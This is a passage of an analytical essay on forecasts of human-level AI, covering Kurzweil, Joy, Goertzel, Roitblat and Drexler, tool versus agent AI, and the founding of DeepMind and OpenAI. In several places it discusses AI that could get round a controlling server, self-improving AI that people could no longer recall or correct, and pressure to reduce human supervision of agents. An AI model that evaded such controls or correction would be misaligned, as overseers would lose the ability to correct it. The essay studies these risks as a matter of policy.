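The date of 2045 comes from a separate calculation, which AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* reconstructs from the book. Kurzweil put the thinking of all living people at about 10²⁶ calculations per second, or roughly 10¹⁰ people at 10¹⁶ each. He projected that in the early 2030s $1,000 would buy 10¹⁷ calculations per second and the world would spend $10¹² a year on computing. A year's purchases would then provide 10⁹ × 10¹⁷, or 10²⁶, calculations per second, matching his estimate for all living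 people. By the mid-2040s, when he places the Singularity, $1,000 would buy 10²⁶, and a year's purchases would provide a billion times that estimate. AI Impacts asks why the earlier date would not already be disruptive enough, and the choice of a billion looks arbitrary.

### A plan without a planner

A fast computer still needs a program, and Kurzweil wrote that there was "a specific game plan" for supplying one: work out the human brain's methods and run them on modern computers. Brain scanners were improving every year, and researchers had already turned their data into working models of a couple of dozen brain regions, including the cerebellum, which holds more than half the brain's neurons. He expected detailed models of all the several hundred regions within twenty years. Engineers would extract the brain's principles and add them to the methods AI researchers already had, much as aircraft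 designers built aviation on a principle of airflow. They would not have to copy anyone's brain neuron by neuron.

Kurzweil argued that building human-level AI was manageable. The brain has about 100 trillion connections, but the useful information in the human genome compresses to between 30 and 100 million bytes, so the genome cannot list the connections. It must specify simpler processes that lay down partly random wiring, which experience then organises. Engineers had already written longer programs. This is good reason to think the brain's starting design is compact, but a compact design can still be very hard to discover.

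Kurzweil thus sees society's path to human-level AI as incremental and the method as deliberate. He says that scientists study the brain for many reasons, including the treatment of disease, and that their separate efforts will add up to what AI needs. So his "game plan" is a forecast of what many groups will produce, not a plan that anyone has adopted. On this reading the two views are compatible, since a society can develop all the parts of a mind without anyone deciding to build a whole one.

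Kurzweil's method leaves at least one explicit choice near the end, which a government could try to forbid. Even if models of several hundred brain regions were made for medical research, someone would have to combine them into a general intelligence, and would know what the combination was for. Kurzweil reasons similarly about physics experiments that might go disastrously wrong. He thinks people are unlikely to cause such a disaster by accident, because even an atomic bomb took an extensive and precise engineering project. The same reasoning applies to a machine built on the principles of the brain.

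### Broad and fine-grained relinquishment

Kurzweil does not think a ban would work. Relinquishment is a society's decision not to develop a technology, or part of one, and he distinguishes its versions by how much people would give up. Theodore Kaczynski, the American terrorist known as the Unabomber, wanted to renounce all modern technology. The environmental writer Bill McKibben thought people already had enough technology and should stop there. A more modest proposal is to abandon a single field, such as nanotechnology, the engineering of matter at the molecular scale. Kurzweil calls even this "broad" relinquishment and rejects it.

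Kurzweil argues that nanotechnology is emerging through many small steps as every industry shrinks its parts, so there is no central programme for a government to close. The benefits and dangers also come from the same research. For example, the genetic methods that may cure cancer could also help a terrorist design a virus. To remove the dangers, a society would therefore have to give up most technological progress, which would be economic suicide for any country or company that did it alone. Only a worldwide totalitarian government could force everyone to do it. Even then, he argues, some of the work would continue underground, leaving the tools with reckless people instead of the scientists who might have built defences.

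Kurzweil accepts fine-grained relinquishment, meaning giving up particular dangerous things within a field. The Foresight Institute, an organisation set up to prepare society for nanotechnology, had proposed that engineers not build machines that could copy themselves in the natural environment. Another proposal was to make every such machine fetch its copying instructions from a secure central server, which could withhold them. Kurzweil also admired the biologists who paused gene-splicing research in 1975 until they had agreed on safety rules at Asilomar, in California. He counts ordinary safety regulation as fine-grained relinquishment and accepts that short, well-targeted moratoriums may sometimes be necessary.

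All those examples come from biology and nanotechnology. Kurzweil offers no equivalent for AI, because the central server works only if the machines it controls are not intelligent enough to get round it. He proposes instead an open market in which AI advances by increments, each "subject to market acceptance". He argues that people would buy what suited them, so the technology would absorb their values. He admits that his hope of AI picking up good values from the society around it is vague. He thinks secret government programmes, together with the underground work that controls would provoke, would make dangerous uses more likely to prevail. He does not object to large public projects as such, and he urged Congress to fund one against engineered viruses on the scale of the Manhattan Project.

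Market acceptance is a weak safeguard. Customers reject a product that fails them, but have little reason to reject one that harms somebody else or will become dangerous only in a later version. And they can like things that are bad for them. Markets also give the most weight to the values of those with the most to spend. The New Republic's *The Machines Are Proving Ray Kurzweil Right* (2024) makes the related complaint that Kurzweil shows little suspicion in his latest book of what rich states and companies might want from the technology.

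Kurzweil is also confident because he expects strong AI to share human values, since people will have merged with it. This depends on whether the merger comes before strong AI. In 2005 he expected mature nanotechnology around 2025, so the tiny robots that were to link brains to computers would have been ready shortly before strong AI arrived in 2029. *The Singularity is Nearer* (2024) still dates human-level AI to 2029 but places the linking of brains to cloud computers in the 2030s. On this timetable, people would have to live for some years with AI that is not part of them.

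### Joy's reply

The best-known case for relinquishment is Joy (2000), *Why the future doesn't need us*. Bill Joy, a co-founder and chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, traced it to a conversation in a hotel bar in the autumn of 1998, when he heard Kurzweil say that people would become robots or fuse with them. Kurzweil gave him part of his next book to read, and Joy described how uneasy it made him.

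Joy accepted Kurzweil's premise almost entirely. In genetics, nanotechnology and robotics, he wrote, "a sequence of small, individually sensible advances" leads to great power and therefore great danger. Governments had developed nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, mostly in military laboratories, whereas companies were developing the new technologies for profit. He thought that small groups would eventually need only knowledge to misuse these technologies, not rare materials or large plants. He also saw the problem in his own job designing computer chips, where he had never felt that he was building an intelligent machine. But if computers reached human-level power by about 2030, he might be making tools for a technology that would replace the human species. He had never chosen that result, and the prospect of it made him "very uncomfortable".

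Joy looked to the atomic bomb for a lesson about stopping work on a technology. American scientists had built it for fear that Hitler would get one first. After Germany surrendered, some of the physicists thought the work should perhaps end, but Robert Oppenheimer, who led it, argued for going on. Joy suspected the real reason was momentum, since the first test was nearly ready. A year later the United States proposed to the United Nations that an international agency take over nuclear weapons work, but the plan failed. Joy regarded this as a lost opportunity to relinquish a technology. The failure is also evidence against relinquishment as a remedy, because governments could not agree to give up nuclear weapons even though these had few builders and needed scarce materials.

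Joy nonetheless concluded that the only realistic alternative was relinquishment, which meant limiting the development of technologies that were too dangerous (quoted in Danaylov, 2010, *Bill Joy At TED*). *Embrace, Don't Relinquish, the Future* (2000), an angry response that Kurzweil later hosted on his website, appeared within weeks. It called Joy's ideas about relinquishment unrealistic and accused him of ignoring people who had already thought deeply about the issues.

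Kurzweil's answer in 2005 was friendlier. He said that he and Joy agreed that technology should advance, and differed over how finely to draw the limits. He asked whether anyone would tell millions of cancer patients that society was cancelling their treatments because a terrorist might misuse the research. As evidence that defences can keep up, he cited computer viruses, which an almost unregulated industry had contained by responding to each new threat. Joy had already pointed out that a computer virus at worst disables a machine or a network, whereas an engineered plague kills people. Kurzweil replied that software already ran hospitals and emergency call centres, and that people would fight a deadly threat much harder than a nuisance. Even if they did, their efforts might not produce results in time to stop a plague.

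Joy and Kurzweil were closer on the odds than their conclusions suggest. Joy reports Kurzweil's estimate that humanity had "a better than even chance of making it through", along with his warning that people had always accused him of optimism. Neither foresaw that the most capable AI would need enormous data centres. Joy thought knowledge would be enough to build it, and Kurzweil thought the work would be too dispersed to stop. So far, the need for large facilities has made AI more like the atomic bomb than either of them expected.

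### Getting it right the first time

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, raised a different difficulty, that nobody can recall an AI once it can improve itself. Its initial design must therefore contain what he called "zero nonrecoverable errors". Kurzweil cites this argument in his book without disputing it. He responds that no absolute protection against strong AI exists and that the open market offers the best conditions available.

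This is hard to reconcile with a passage earlier in the same chapter, where he agrees with those who say that people cannot rely on trial and error when humanity's survival is at stake. Market acceptance is a form of trial and error in which customers discover a fault and complain or buy something else, and the maker fixes the product or loses money. This works well for improving a speech recogniser, but not when a fault could leave no one alive or able to respond.

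Kurzweil gives a better answer elsewhere in the book, where he discusses what happens after machines reach human level. He denies that their self-improvement will be explosive right away. A hundred people taken from a shopping mall, he argues, would not get far in improving human intelligence, even if they had the design of the brain. A hundred trained scientists would do better, and the equivalent of a million such scientists working at machine speed would do much better still. But machines would need time to master all the necessary skills, so he expected a period of consolidation between 2029 and the mid-2040s.

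If he is right about that interval, developers would have years to find mistakes while they could still undo them. Yudkowsky's condition would apply only to the first system that people could no longer correct. Someone would still have to recognise that system before switching it on, and market pressure would not reveal which system it was. The interval may also be shorter than Kurzweil supposed. His shopping-mall example assumes that human-level AI starts out with the abilities of an average person. But current models already write software and prove theorems at a level few people reach, so human-level AI may begin with many of the skills that he thought it would take years to acquire.

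### The forecasts so far

| Forecast in 2005 | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Computing power per dollar doubles about every year | It has doubled about every 16 months, by Kurzweil's later figure |
| $1,000 buys 10¹⁶ calculations per second by 2020 | $1,000 bought a little over 10¹⁴ on the latest machine in his 2024 chart |
| Effective models of the whole brain by the mid-2020s | Nobody has one |
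| Mature molecular nanotechnology around 2025 | Nobody has it |
| Human-level AI by 2029 | Close, with three years left |

Kurzweil's computing forecast was good, but it predicted growth that was too fast. A dollar bought about 11,200 times as much computing power when he was writing his 2024 book as it had in 2005. Doubling every year for 18 years would have given 2¹⁸, or about 262,000 times as much. At the actual rate of growth, reaching that level would take about six more years. The New Republic credits many of his long-range claims about computing with near-perfect accuracy, which is a little generous. But he did get the direction and rough scale right over almost two decades, which few forecasters do.

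Kurzweil still relies on the same curve. He told Science Friday that he had used his chart of computing prices for most of his predictions. He had estimated that matching people would take about a trillion calculations per second, and that this would come in 2029. His 2005 estimate was ten thousand times higher. The chart counts calculations per dollar, so the two numbers may not measure exactly the same thing, but an estimate that can change this much without changing the date does little to support the date.

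The forecast of human-level AI has nevertheless held up very well. Kurzweil cites a 2018 survey in which experts put it around 2060. While he was drafting his book, the consensus on Metaculus, a forecasting website, was between the 2040s and the 2050s. It reached his date of 2029 by May 2022 and later moved as early as 2026, which he remarks put him among the cautious forecasters. Quiggin (2026), in *The Singularity has been postponed*, reissued his sceptical 2005 review of Kurzweil with a subtitle comparing superhuman AI to fusion power, as something always 20 years away. That comparison was reasonable in 2005, but by October 2026 AI was already superhuman at many kinds of intellectual work.

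Whether Kurzweil's forecast proves exactly right will depend on which definition of AGI is used. In June 2024 he emailed the psychologist and AI critic Gary Marcus to say that he had not changed his forecast. In the message, which Marcus (2024) printed in *Clarification from Ray Kurzweil*, he defined AGI as AI that can perform any cognitive task an educated human can. He added that matching the best poets was a higher bar and might take longer. But in a later conversation, reported in TWiT's *Beyond AGI*, he defined AGI as the ability to do what an expert in every field can do, all at once. A machine could meet the first definition years before the second. By his own assessment, given in the same report, 86% of the 147 predictions he made in 1999 about 2009 were correct to within a year.

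### Computation without understanding

Brooks objects to arguments of this kind because more computation does not bring understanding by itself. Jaron Lanier, a pioneer of virtual reality, made the point more rudely, accusing Kurzweil and others of assuming that the software would simply appear. Kurzweil agreed that hardware was "necessary but not sufficient", as AI Impacts records, and pointed to the plan to study the brain.

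He also argued that software was improving faster than people noticed. In 1985 a speech-recognition program cost $5,000, recognized 1,000 words and needed three hours of training on the user's voice. By 2000 a $50 program recognized 100,000 words and needed five minutes. For one standard type of equation, better methods alone cut the number of calculations by a factor of 300,000 between 1945 and 1985. These impressive gains were on problems that programmers already knew how to attack, so they are much weaker evidence about a program that nobody knew how to write. AI Impacts points out that Kurzweil never estimated how fast the relevant knowledge was growing and compared that with hardware, so he gave no good reason to expect both the knowledge and the hardware by 2029.

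AI developers turned out not to need the brain models. Kurzweil recounts much of the story in 2024. As a schoolboy in 1964 he visited the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt, whose Perceptron, a single-layer neural network, could read printed letters. It still worked when Kurzweil covered part of a letter but failed when he changed the size or typeface. Rosenblatt believed that extra layers would solve this, but he had not tried it, and he died in 1971. In 1969 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert proved that a single-layer network could not perform certain simple tasks, and most of the funding disappeared. Between then and 2016, the computing power a dollar buys grew about 2.8-billion-fold. Researchers could now afford to train networks with many layers on enough examples, and the networks worked. Kurzweil writes that one of their chief advantages is that they let people solve problems "without understanding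 them".

Brooks was therefore right that computation was not enough, since the networks also needed data and good ways of learning from it. But they did not need the theory of intelligence that both he and Kurzweil had thought someone would have to work out. Language models learned from text, and their designers took only a loose idea of the neuron from biology.

Kurzweil's 2005 book contained a better guess than the one he emphasised. His team had trained a speech recogniser on thousands of hours of transcribed speech without specifying how many basic sounds English has, and it learned them from the recordings. He also wrote that the hardest part of using a neural network was providing lessons for it to learn from. He presented these learning methods as useful tools among several and expected networks to improve by becoming more like living tissue, but they improved mostly by growing larger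 and training on more data.

The shift from brain research to language models weakens Kurzweil's argument that there is nothing to stop. A great many laboratories study the brain for medical purposes, and no government could end that research without giving up the medical benefits. A leading language model also depends on small steps, including cheaper chips and decades of text that people wrote for their own purposes. But someone then has to gather the text, book the computers and pay for a training run that may last for months.

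## Whether narrow skills can add up to general intelligence

Kurzweil pointed to hundreds of narrow AI systems in use in 2005 and treated them as early stages of human-level AI. He assumed that narrow skills accumulate into general ones. But running a program that reads electrocardiograms alongside one that lands aircraft does not produce a machine that can learn a third job. If narrow work never becomes general, companies could sell better products for a century without reaching human-level AI, which would arrive only if someone deliberately tried to build it.

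### The case that they cannot

Ben Goertzel named this view the "core AGI hypothesis" in 2014. In *Generative AI vs. AGI*, Goertzel (2023) repeats his earlier wording that creating a system with broad scope and a strong ability to generalise is "at bottom qualitatively different" from creating a narrow one. Most researchers at the AGI conferences, which began in 2006, have worked from some version of this assumption. Their reason is that someone usually has to reprogram a narrow system if its task or surroundings change even slightly, whereas people adapt by applying what they learned elsewhere. Adding more narrow systems increases the number of tasks covered but doesn't help with tasks that none of them was built for.

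Goertzel also accepts that generality comes in degrees. He says that no real system could learn everything with limited time and memory, and that human minds combine general ability with specialised mechanisms. He compares AGI to life, which biologists study without an exact definition. These concessions make his hypothesis a claim about engineering, which experience could show to be wrong. They don't refute it, since a high degree of generality may take a different kind of work to reach than a low one.

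Voss and Jovanović explain why narrow work might never become general by distinguishing external from internal intelligence. External intelligence is the programmer's contribution, while a system with internal intelligence acquires knowledge for itself and improves through experience. On this view, joining a chess program to a tax program combines the work of two sets of programmers, but the result still can't work anything out for itself.

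They also describe a "Narrow AI Trap" that can affect even a well-funded project that has a good theory and wants to build AGI. The team wants to show progress quickly, and often the fastest way to raise a test score is to work out a solution themselves and build it into the machine. The score goes up, but the machine is no better at solving problems. An early general system would do badly on existing tests, much as a toddler would lose to a pocket calculator at arithmetic, so a company that went by scores would abandon the general system even though it was more promising.

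Voss and Jovanović favour cognitive architectures, which are designs for the parts of a mind, such as memory and reasoning, and how they work together. Researchers have pursued these for decades, but Voss and Jovanović admit that none has shown enough commercial promise to attract wide use or much money. They blame inefficient designs and the lack of a deep theory of learning. They may be right, but that would mean that aiming at general intelligence has so far been little help to people who lacked the right idea.

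The cognitive scientist Herbert Roitblat (2025), in *Some things to know about achieving artificial general intelligence*, extends the complaint to language models. He calls the part of the problem-solving that people do for a model "anthropogenic debt". People choose the training data, the layers of the network, the measure of success, the problems and the wording of the request. The model itself only adjusts its numerical values to reduce the errors. Roitblat compares this to a runner who drives to within a few feet of a marathon's finishing line and then walks across.

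He doubts that adjustments of this kind can produce insight, and gives an old puzzle as an example. Cut two opposite corners off a checkerboard. Both are the same colour, say red, so 32 black squares and 30 red ones remain. Can 31 dominoes, each the size of two squares, cover the board? Someone could try arrangements one by one, but even an intact board has more than 12 million. The insight is that every domino covers one square of each colour. Thirty-one dominoes would need 31 red squares, and there are only 30, so it can't be done. The same reasoning makes the answer obvious for boards of any size. But until the solver thinks of the colours, no failed attempt is measurably closer to the answer than any other.

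Roitblat thinks that building general intelligence is a problem of this sort. The necessary inventions might not exist in a half-working form that researchers could measure and improve. Progress could seem to stall for years until someone had the right idea, after which the remaining step could be small. This would be a serious difficulty for the incremental route, because customers pay for improvements they can see. Someone who pursued general intelligence deliberately could keep funding the work through the stall, but would have no better idea of how much remained to be done.

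He also argues that test scores can't settle the matter, because a right answer doesn't reveal the method behind it. One test, ARC-AGI, is a set of puzzles in which the solver works out from a few examples the rule that changes one coloured grid into another. A developer could generate a huge number of plausible grids, pay people to label the rules and train a model on the labels. A high score would then reflect the labellers' reasoning.

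Part of this argument is now out of date. Roitblat wrote that models could repeat insights that people had published but could not solve an insight problem with no known answer. Models have since solved problems whose answers no one could have labelled in advance. They have proved new mathematical results, and the newsletter writer TheZvi reports in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* that Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released in November 2026, solved two open problems in theoretical physics.

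The newest version of the grid test, ARC-AGI-3, makes the solver explore an unfamiliar environment. GPT-6 Astra needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of the levels. In a comment OpenAI published, Greg Kamradt of the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, said the model had also become more efficient at learning to solve such environments. According to the software company MindStudio, the foundation cautioned that a near-perfect score does not prove general intelligence. Roitblat's logical point therefore still stands, but it matters less for human-level AI than for a human-like mind, because human-level AI only has to do the work, by whatever method. Knowing the method mainly helps predict how a system will handle tasks that nobody has tried it on.

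### The case that they can

Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, expected general intelligence to come from a series of commercial products. In his book *Robot* (1999), he forecast four generations of general-purpose robots, about ten years apart. The first, around 2010, would be about as clever as a lizard and do chores that programmers had spelled out. The second, at the level of a mouse, would learn from success and failure. The third, comparable to a monkey, would rehearse a task in a simulated world before attempting it. The fourth, around 2040, would reason as people do. Each generation would be useful enough to sell, so manufacturers would not need to plan beyond their next model.

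Moravec was following the order of evolution, in which animals moved and perceived long before any of them reasoned. His series of products might still have worked, but AI has developed in nearly the reverse order, with language models proving theorems before robots could reliably tidy a kitchen. General models are now moving into robotics. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO* reports that Fable 5.2 scored 64.9% on RoboDojo, a test with a simulated two-armed robot, beating most AI systems built to control robots. The previous version scored 27.6%. Anthropic says the improvement extends to physical robots, including on tasks it never explicitly trained the model to do.

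In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his early writing on nanotechnology, gives a much more detailed account of how narrow systems could reach full breadth. He starts by arguing that if AI gradually becomes able to automate every human task, it will also gradually automate AI research, because that research consists of human tasks such as devising training methods and searching for better network designs. Each advance will then help to produce the next. The improvement takes place across the whole technology, so no machine has to rewrite itself.

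Drexler thinks of the AI systems this research would produce as providing services, such as translating a page or recognising a face. If one of those services is developing new ones, a customer who needs a skill that no existing system has can order a system that has it. Together the systems can do everything, though no single one can. Drexler calls this comprehensive AI services, and says that "comprehensive" here means in effect what "general" means in AGI.

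Drexler's main example is engineering design. Suppose a town wants a footbridge over a river. On his scheme, the work might go like this:

1. One service talks to the town's officials, looks at their sketches and produces a rough description of what they want.
2. Another turns the description into exact requirements for length, load, cost and clearance for boats, and goes back to the officials where their wishes conflict.
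3. A third proposes designs. Other services simulate each one and score it against the requirements, and the cycle repeats until the scores are good.
4. A shared library supplies useful pieces of earlier designs and stores the new ones.
5. Separate services check the best candidates, compare them with rival proposals and explain the costs and risks. The officials choose.
6. Once the bridge is open, information about how it performs goes to the services that develop design software, and they produce a better version for the next town.

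None of these services has the goal of getting a bridge built or works on improving itself. Drexler argues that a single general agent would have to perform the same subtasks internally, where people would find it harder to test each one separately.

The officials might then ask how the bridge's piers would affect a rare fish, a question that no service can answer. Drexler pictures all possible tasks as a floor and the services as tiles. Narrow services are small tiles, and the question about the fish falls in a gap between them. He imagines a second layer of larger tiles beneath the first, made up of services that develop other services. These are slower and more expensive the first time, but they can fill the gap.

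He also suggests how the system might find the right tile. Engineers could train it to represent every task and service as a vector, or list of numbers, so that a task's vector points in nearly the same direction as the vector of a service suited to it. A common measure of this is cosine similarity, which for a task vector *t* and a service vector *s* is *t·s* divided by the product of their lengths. It equals 1 when the two point the same way and is close to 0 for most unrelated pairs when the lists are long. The system would send each task to the services with the highest similarity. The Chinese retailer Alibaba was already using this kind of matching to recommend products from a catalogue of billions of items.

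The difficult part is dividing up the job. A person or system has to see that a footbridge raises a question about fish, decide which services to consult, and notice when their answers conflict. Drexler treats this coordination as one more service, but a coordinator that could do it for any job would have much of what Goertzel means by general intelligence. Drexler objects that the idea of an AGI agent hides the complexity of the work, but his own model may hide some of it in the coordinator.

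Drexler's model is also unusual in putting the deliberate decision after incremental development. Companies would reach full breadth by building services that people wanted, and someone would then use those services to build a general agent. He thinks this will probably happen unless people actively prevent it, because so many want to achieve the dream of AGI. Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* likewise reports that he assumes someone will build a general agent eventually, though he doesn't think the world will need it by then.

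### Tools and agents

In this dispute, an agent is a system that pursues a goal by choosing and taking its own actions, while a tool supplies an answer and leaves the action to a person. Drexler claims that general agents offer "no compelling value" because services can do what people want done, such as driving a car or proving a theorem. The pseudonymous essayist Gwern Branwen disagrees, arguing in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that agents will outcompete tools because they will be more intelligent and more economically valuable.

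The economic argument is that a system is slower and more expensive if a person has to approve everything it does. The argument about intelligence rests on Gwern's claim that all problems are reinforcement-learning problems, in which a system acts, measures how well the action worked and adjusts. For example, a tool that reads medical scans learns from whatever scans people give it. An agent could also choose which scan to order next, how long to study a difficult one and which of its mistakes to practise on, so it should learn more from the same effort. If that is right, a developer who wants only a better tool has a reason to make it more of an agent.

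Drexler answers the economic argument in his report. He grants that machines will have to act on their own where speed is decisive, as in missile defence or rapid financial trading. But he thinks good judgement matters more than speed in large strategic decisions, and that an AI able to make an excellent decision could instead offer several excellent options, from which a person in a hurry could pick one in seconds. He also expects senior people to want to keep their authority. He is not against agents as such, since he counts those with limited tasks among the services. In a later post, quoted in *Unfortunately, I think that tool AIs want to become agents*, he writes that the importance of concerns about agents is "assumed, not debated".

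This answer is more convincing for a head of state than for a firm. A president makes a few major decisions a year and has time to read the options, but a firm that uses AI for thousands of small decisions an hour has to pay for every human check. Bayesian Investor (2022) draws a comparison with shareholders, who reward companies for expected profits and make little effort to predict their research spending. Supervision is costly, so people will be tempted to give highly capable systems more freedom. Bayesian Investor also takes the comparison as weak evidence that people will put off the risky parts until the systems are already superhuman.

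By late 2026, the market largely supported Gwern's view. Developers sell their leading models as agents, and customers give these agents long jobs. An Anthropic engineer asked Fable 5.2 to design a prototype operating system, starting from an empty folder. Hindustan Times reports that the model coordinated more than 1,000 subagents for eight days, and that the result boots on a laptop and has its own windows, login screen and file storage. Drexler was right that a large job would involve a division of labour, but the subagents were general models with different instructions, so nobody had to develop a specialist for each part.

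### General ability from one training process

Neither Goertzel nor Drexler expected much general ability to come from training one network to predict text. The training rewards the network for learning whatever helps it predict the next word, including some law when the text is a legal judgment and some mathematics when it is a proof. The network uses the same adjustable values for both. Developers did not build separate systems for law and mathematics and then join them, nor did they first discover the principle that Goertzel thought was missing.

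Goertzel responded in 2023 that language models are still narrow, although they cover a broader range than any one person's mind. He prefers to call them "closed-scope". They can do many of the tasks that people have demonstrated on the Internet, but those tasks reflect what people knew at the time of training. Humans keep inventing new tasks, and much of what is on the Internet would have baffled everyone a hundred years ago. He concluded that improving such models step by step was not a practical way to reach human-level AGI with realistically obtainable computing power, although they might become part of a larger design. The new proofs and the ARC-AGI-3 result make it hard to maintain that current models can handle only what people have already shown them. His claim may still be true of inventing whole new fields of work, which is a much higher standard.

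Drexler wrote in 2019 that it was hard to imagine what it could even mean for a single system to generalise across all human knowledge. His favourite example, machine translation, suggested an answer. He observed that a translation program would improve if it learned from an unlimited range of text, including chemistry, history and psychology, but he expected it to use that knowledge only for translating. Developers did train networks on such a wide range of text, and the networks could do much more than translate.

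He was more accurate about what happens inside a network. He described a 2017 translation system that contained thousands of small networks and a component that sent each fragment of a sentence to a few of them. During training, the small networks specialised in different features of language, although nobody had assigned them any. Narrow skills can therefore work together inside a general system. But these specialists developed together in a single training process, and companies did not build and sell them one by one.

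Designing a protein usually takes several specialised AI models, but OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities*, published in November 2026, describes how the company's general models did much of this work using only reasoning and ordinary programming tools. A protein is a chain of chemical units called amino acids, and their order helps determine the shape it folds into. OpenAI gave GPT-6.2 the structures of five target proteins, marked where a small new protein should attach to each, and had the model write code that generated suitable shapes. A specialised model then supplied the amino-acid sequences, and others helped choose which candidates to make.

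OpenAI's laboratory partner, Onava, tested 322 candidate proteins, and 35 of them (10.9%) attached to their targets. Infobae's *OpenAI afirmó que GPT-6 diseñó proteínas que se unieron a cinco objetivos* (2026) reports between 1 and 18 successes per target. An earlier study of RFdiffusion, a specialised design model, reported higher success rates, though these depend on how strictly researchers filter the candidates before testing them. In a computer test of building proteins around a required feature, 43.7% of an unreleased OpenAI model's designs met the criteria, compared with 27.8% of RFdiffusion's.

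The general models also did poorly at predicting a protein's complete shape from its sequence, a standard task scored from 0 to 1 by how well the prediction matches the true shape. OpenAI's internal model averaged 0.38 and the specialised ESMFold2 averaged 0.93, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 称 GPT-6 无需“外援”即可设计蛋白质，实验室初步验证有效*. UA.News' *OpenAI says 11% of its protein designs bound to targets* reports that Joy Jiao, who leads life sciences research at OpenAI, said key stages still need specialised systems. Some scientists suspect that the models partly reproduce their training data. As evidence against this, OpenAI cites two sequences that GPT-6.2 proposed for the same new shape. They differed at 44 positions, and both showed signs of binding.

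The procedure rather resembles Drexler's footbridge, with one system proposing shapes and others filling in and checking. But the general model took over a step that specialised models used to do, and nobody had to combine those models into a broader one first. Its generality was also useful in itself, because researchers could give GPT-6.2 a different task by rewriting the request, whereas a specialised model accepts only certain kinds of input. Drexler gave this advantage too little weight. Kasanmascheff reports in *OpenAI* that Martin Pačesa, a structural biologist at the University of Zurich, thinks specialised models will mostly stay ahead on individual tasks. Even if he is right, customers may still choose the system that does everything fairly well.

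General models also have gaps in ordinary office work. Hindustan Times reports that Google's Gemini 4 Carbon led AutomationBench, a test of business workflows, with 53.9%, while Fable 5.2 scored 51.4% and GPT-6 Astra 41.4%. A model's rank on that test was a poor guide to its rank on FrontierSWE v2, a programming test, where Fable 5.2 scored 69.9%, GPT-6 Astra 65.5% and Gemini 4 Carbon 61.2%.

GPT-6 Astra mastered the unfamiliar puzzles of ARC-AGI-3 but scored less than half on business workflows. This fits Voss and Jovanović's suspicion that a machine can pass many tests and still fall short at a job, and it supports Roitblat's distrust of any one benchmark as a measure of generality. But the workflow scores count against Roitblat's suggestion that there may be no partial success to measure, because scoring about half is a partial success at useful work.

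One Useful Thing's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* gives a more generous verdict, based on trials of the model on several kinds of work. It defines AGI as AI that is as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks done on a computer. In one trial, the newsletter's author asked Fable 5.2 to start a business that would earn at least $20,000 a year. The model considered 22 ideas, chose a service that would tell equipment salespeople about forthcoming public projects, and read the agendas of 201 local governments to produce the first issues. The newsletter calls the model "almost" AGI, with important areas where it still falls well behind people. An employer who has to rely on every part of the work will apply a stricter standard than someone trying out the model.

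### What would show that an ingredient is missing

The gaps in what current models can do have two plausible explanations. The models may lack something essential, such as the judgement to tell a good idea from one that only looks good. Or they may have that judgement in a weak form that ordinary training will strengthen. One round of tests can't distinguish these explanations, but tests over several generations of models could. If developers spent heavily on an ability and it stayed flat while everything else improved, that would be good evidence that the models lacked something essential. Long-term memory looked like this for a while. In tests by Hendrycks and colleagues, GPT-5 did far better than GPT-4 overall but no better on long-term memory, though two models are too few to establish a pattern.

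Voss and Jovanović's view would also gain support if training on some tasks did not improve performance on others. The checkerboard puzzle suggests a simple version of this test. A model that has only searched through arrangements has to start again when the board gets bigger, whereas one that uses the argument about colours can answer at once. If training on hundreds of one employer's tasks raised scores on those tasks but not on another employer's, Voss and Jovanović would have a strong case that the judgement still came from the people who designed the training. Their case would be stronger still if a system built on another principle then learned both employers' tasks from a little experience.

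Even that would not show that building human-level AI requires anyone to look for the ingredient. A company might improve its assistant's memory because customers complained that it forgot things. Roitblat's own example of a crucial insight is backpropagation, the method of working out how much each value in a network contributed to an error, which made it practical to train networks with many layers. He notes that several people arrived at it over time. One of them, the Finnish student Seppo Linnainmaa, published the core of the method in a 1970 thesis about how rounding errors build up in long calculations, with no aim of building a mind. To show that human-level AI depends on a deliberate search, someone would need to identify an ingredient that is almost useless until it is nearly complete and that no other line of work is likely to turn up. Only people who wanted human-level AI for its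 own sake would then have a reason to keep paying for the search.

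## Who decided to build general AI, and what a decision can speed up

Some people wanted human-level AI for its own sake. Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London in 2010, and OpenAI followed in San Francisco in 2015. Both adopted general AI as a goal long before anyone knew how to build it. Their early statements and emails show that they intended to build it but did not foresee which method would work or how much it would cost.

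### What the founders wrote

Hassabis first presented DeepMind in public in August 2010, at the Singularity Summit, where Brooks had spoken three years earlier. According to Hal Hodson's *DeepMind and Google*, Hassabis had spent a year trying to get an invitation, mainly to get a minute with the investor Peter Thiel. He told the audience that AI researchers should study the brain's software rather than its hardware. For example, the brain seemed to draw general lessons by replaying experiences during sleep, and he thought AI should do something similar. In *From unlikely start-up to major scientific organisation*, Hassabis (2019) described the company's mission since its founding as "understanding and recreating intelligence itself". In an interview printed in the Deccan Herald, he called his work an "Apollo programme for the 21st century".

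AI researchers' published aims are often weak evidence of what they want, but DeepMind's aim of building general AI is stronger evidence because stating it risked making the company look unserious. In a message to staff that Google DeepMind (2023) published, Hassabis recalled that in 2010 many people thought general AI was far-fetched science fiction. A founder who only wanted to impress investors would probably have picked a more respectable aim.

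The evidence about OpenAI is even better, because the founders' private emails became public when one of them, Elon Musk, sued the company. *OpenAI email archives from Musk v Altman* collects them. In May 2015 Sam Altman, who then ran the start-up programme Y Combinator, wrote to Musk that he had been wondering whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI, and thought the answer was "almost definitely not". If it was going to happen anyway, he wanted someone other than Google to do it first, and he suggested a "Manhattan Project for AI". A month later he described the mission as creating "the first general AI", starting with a team of seven to ten people.

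Altman made an explicit choice. He described the goal as general AI, could have dropped the idea, and started the work. But his reason was that general AI was inevitable, so he saw himself as deciding only who would build it first. Acting on that belief can help make it true, because the new laboratory gave DeepMind a competitor. In 2017, when OpenAI was already running, two other founders, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, told Musk that they shared his fear that Hassabis could create an AGI dictatorship.

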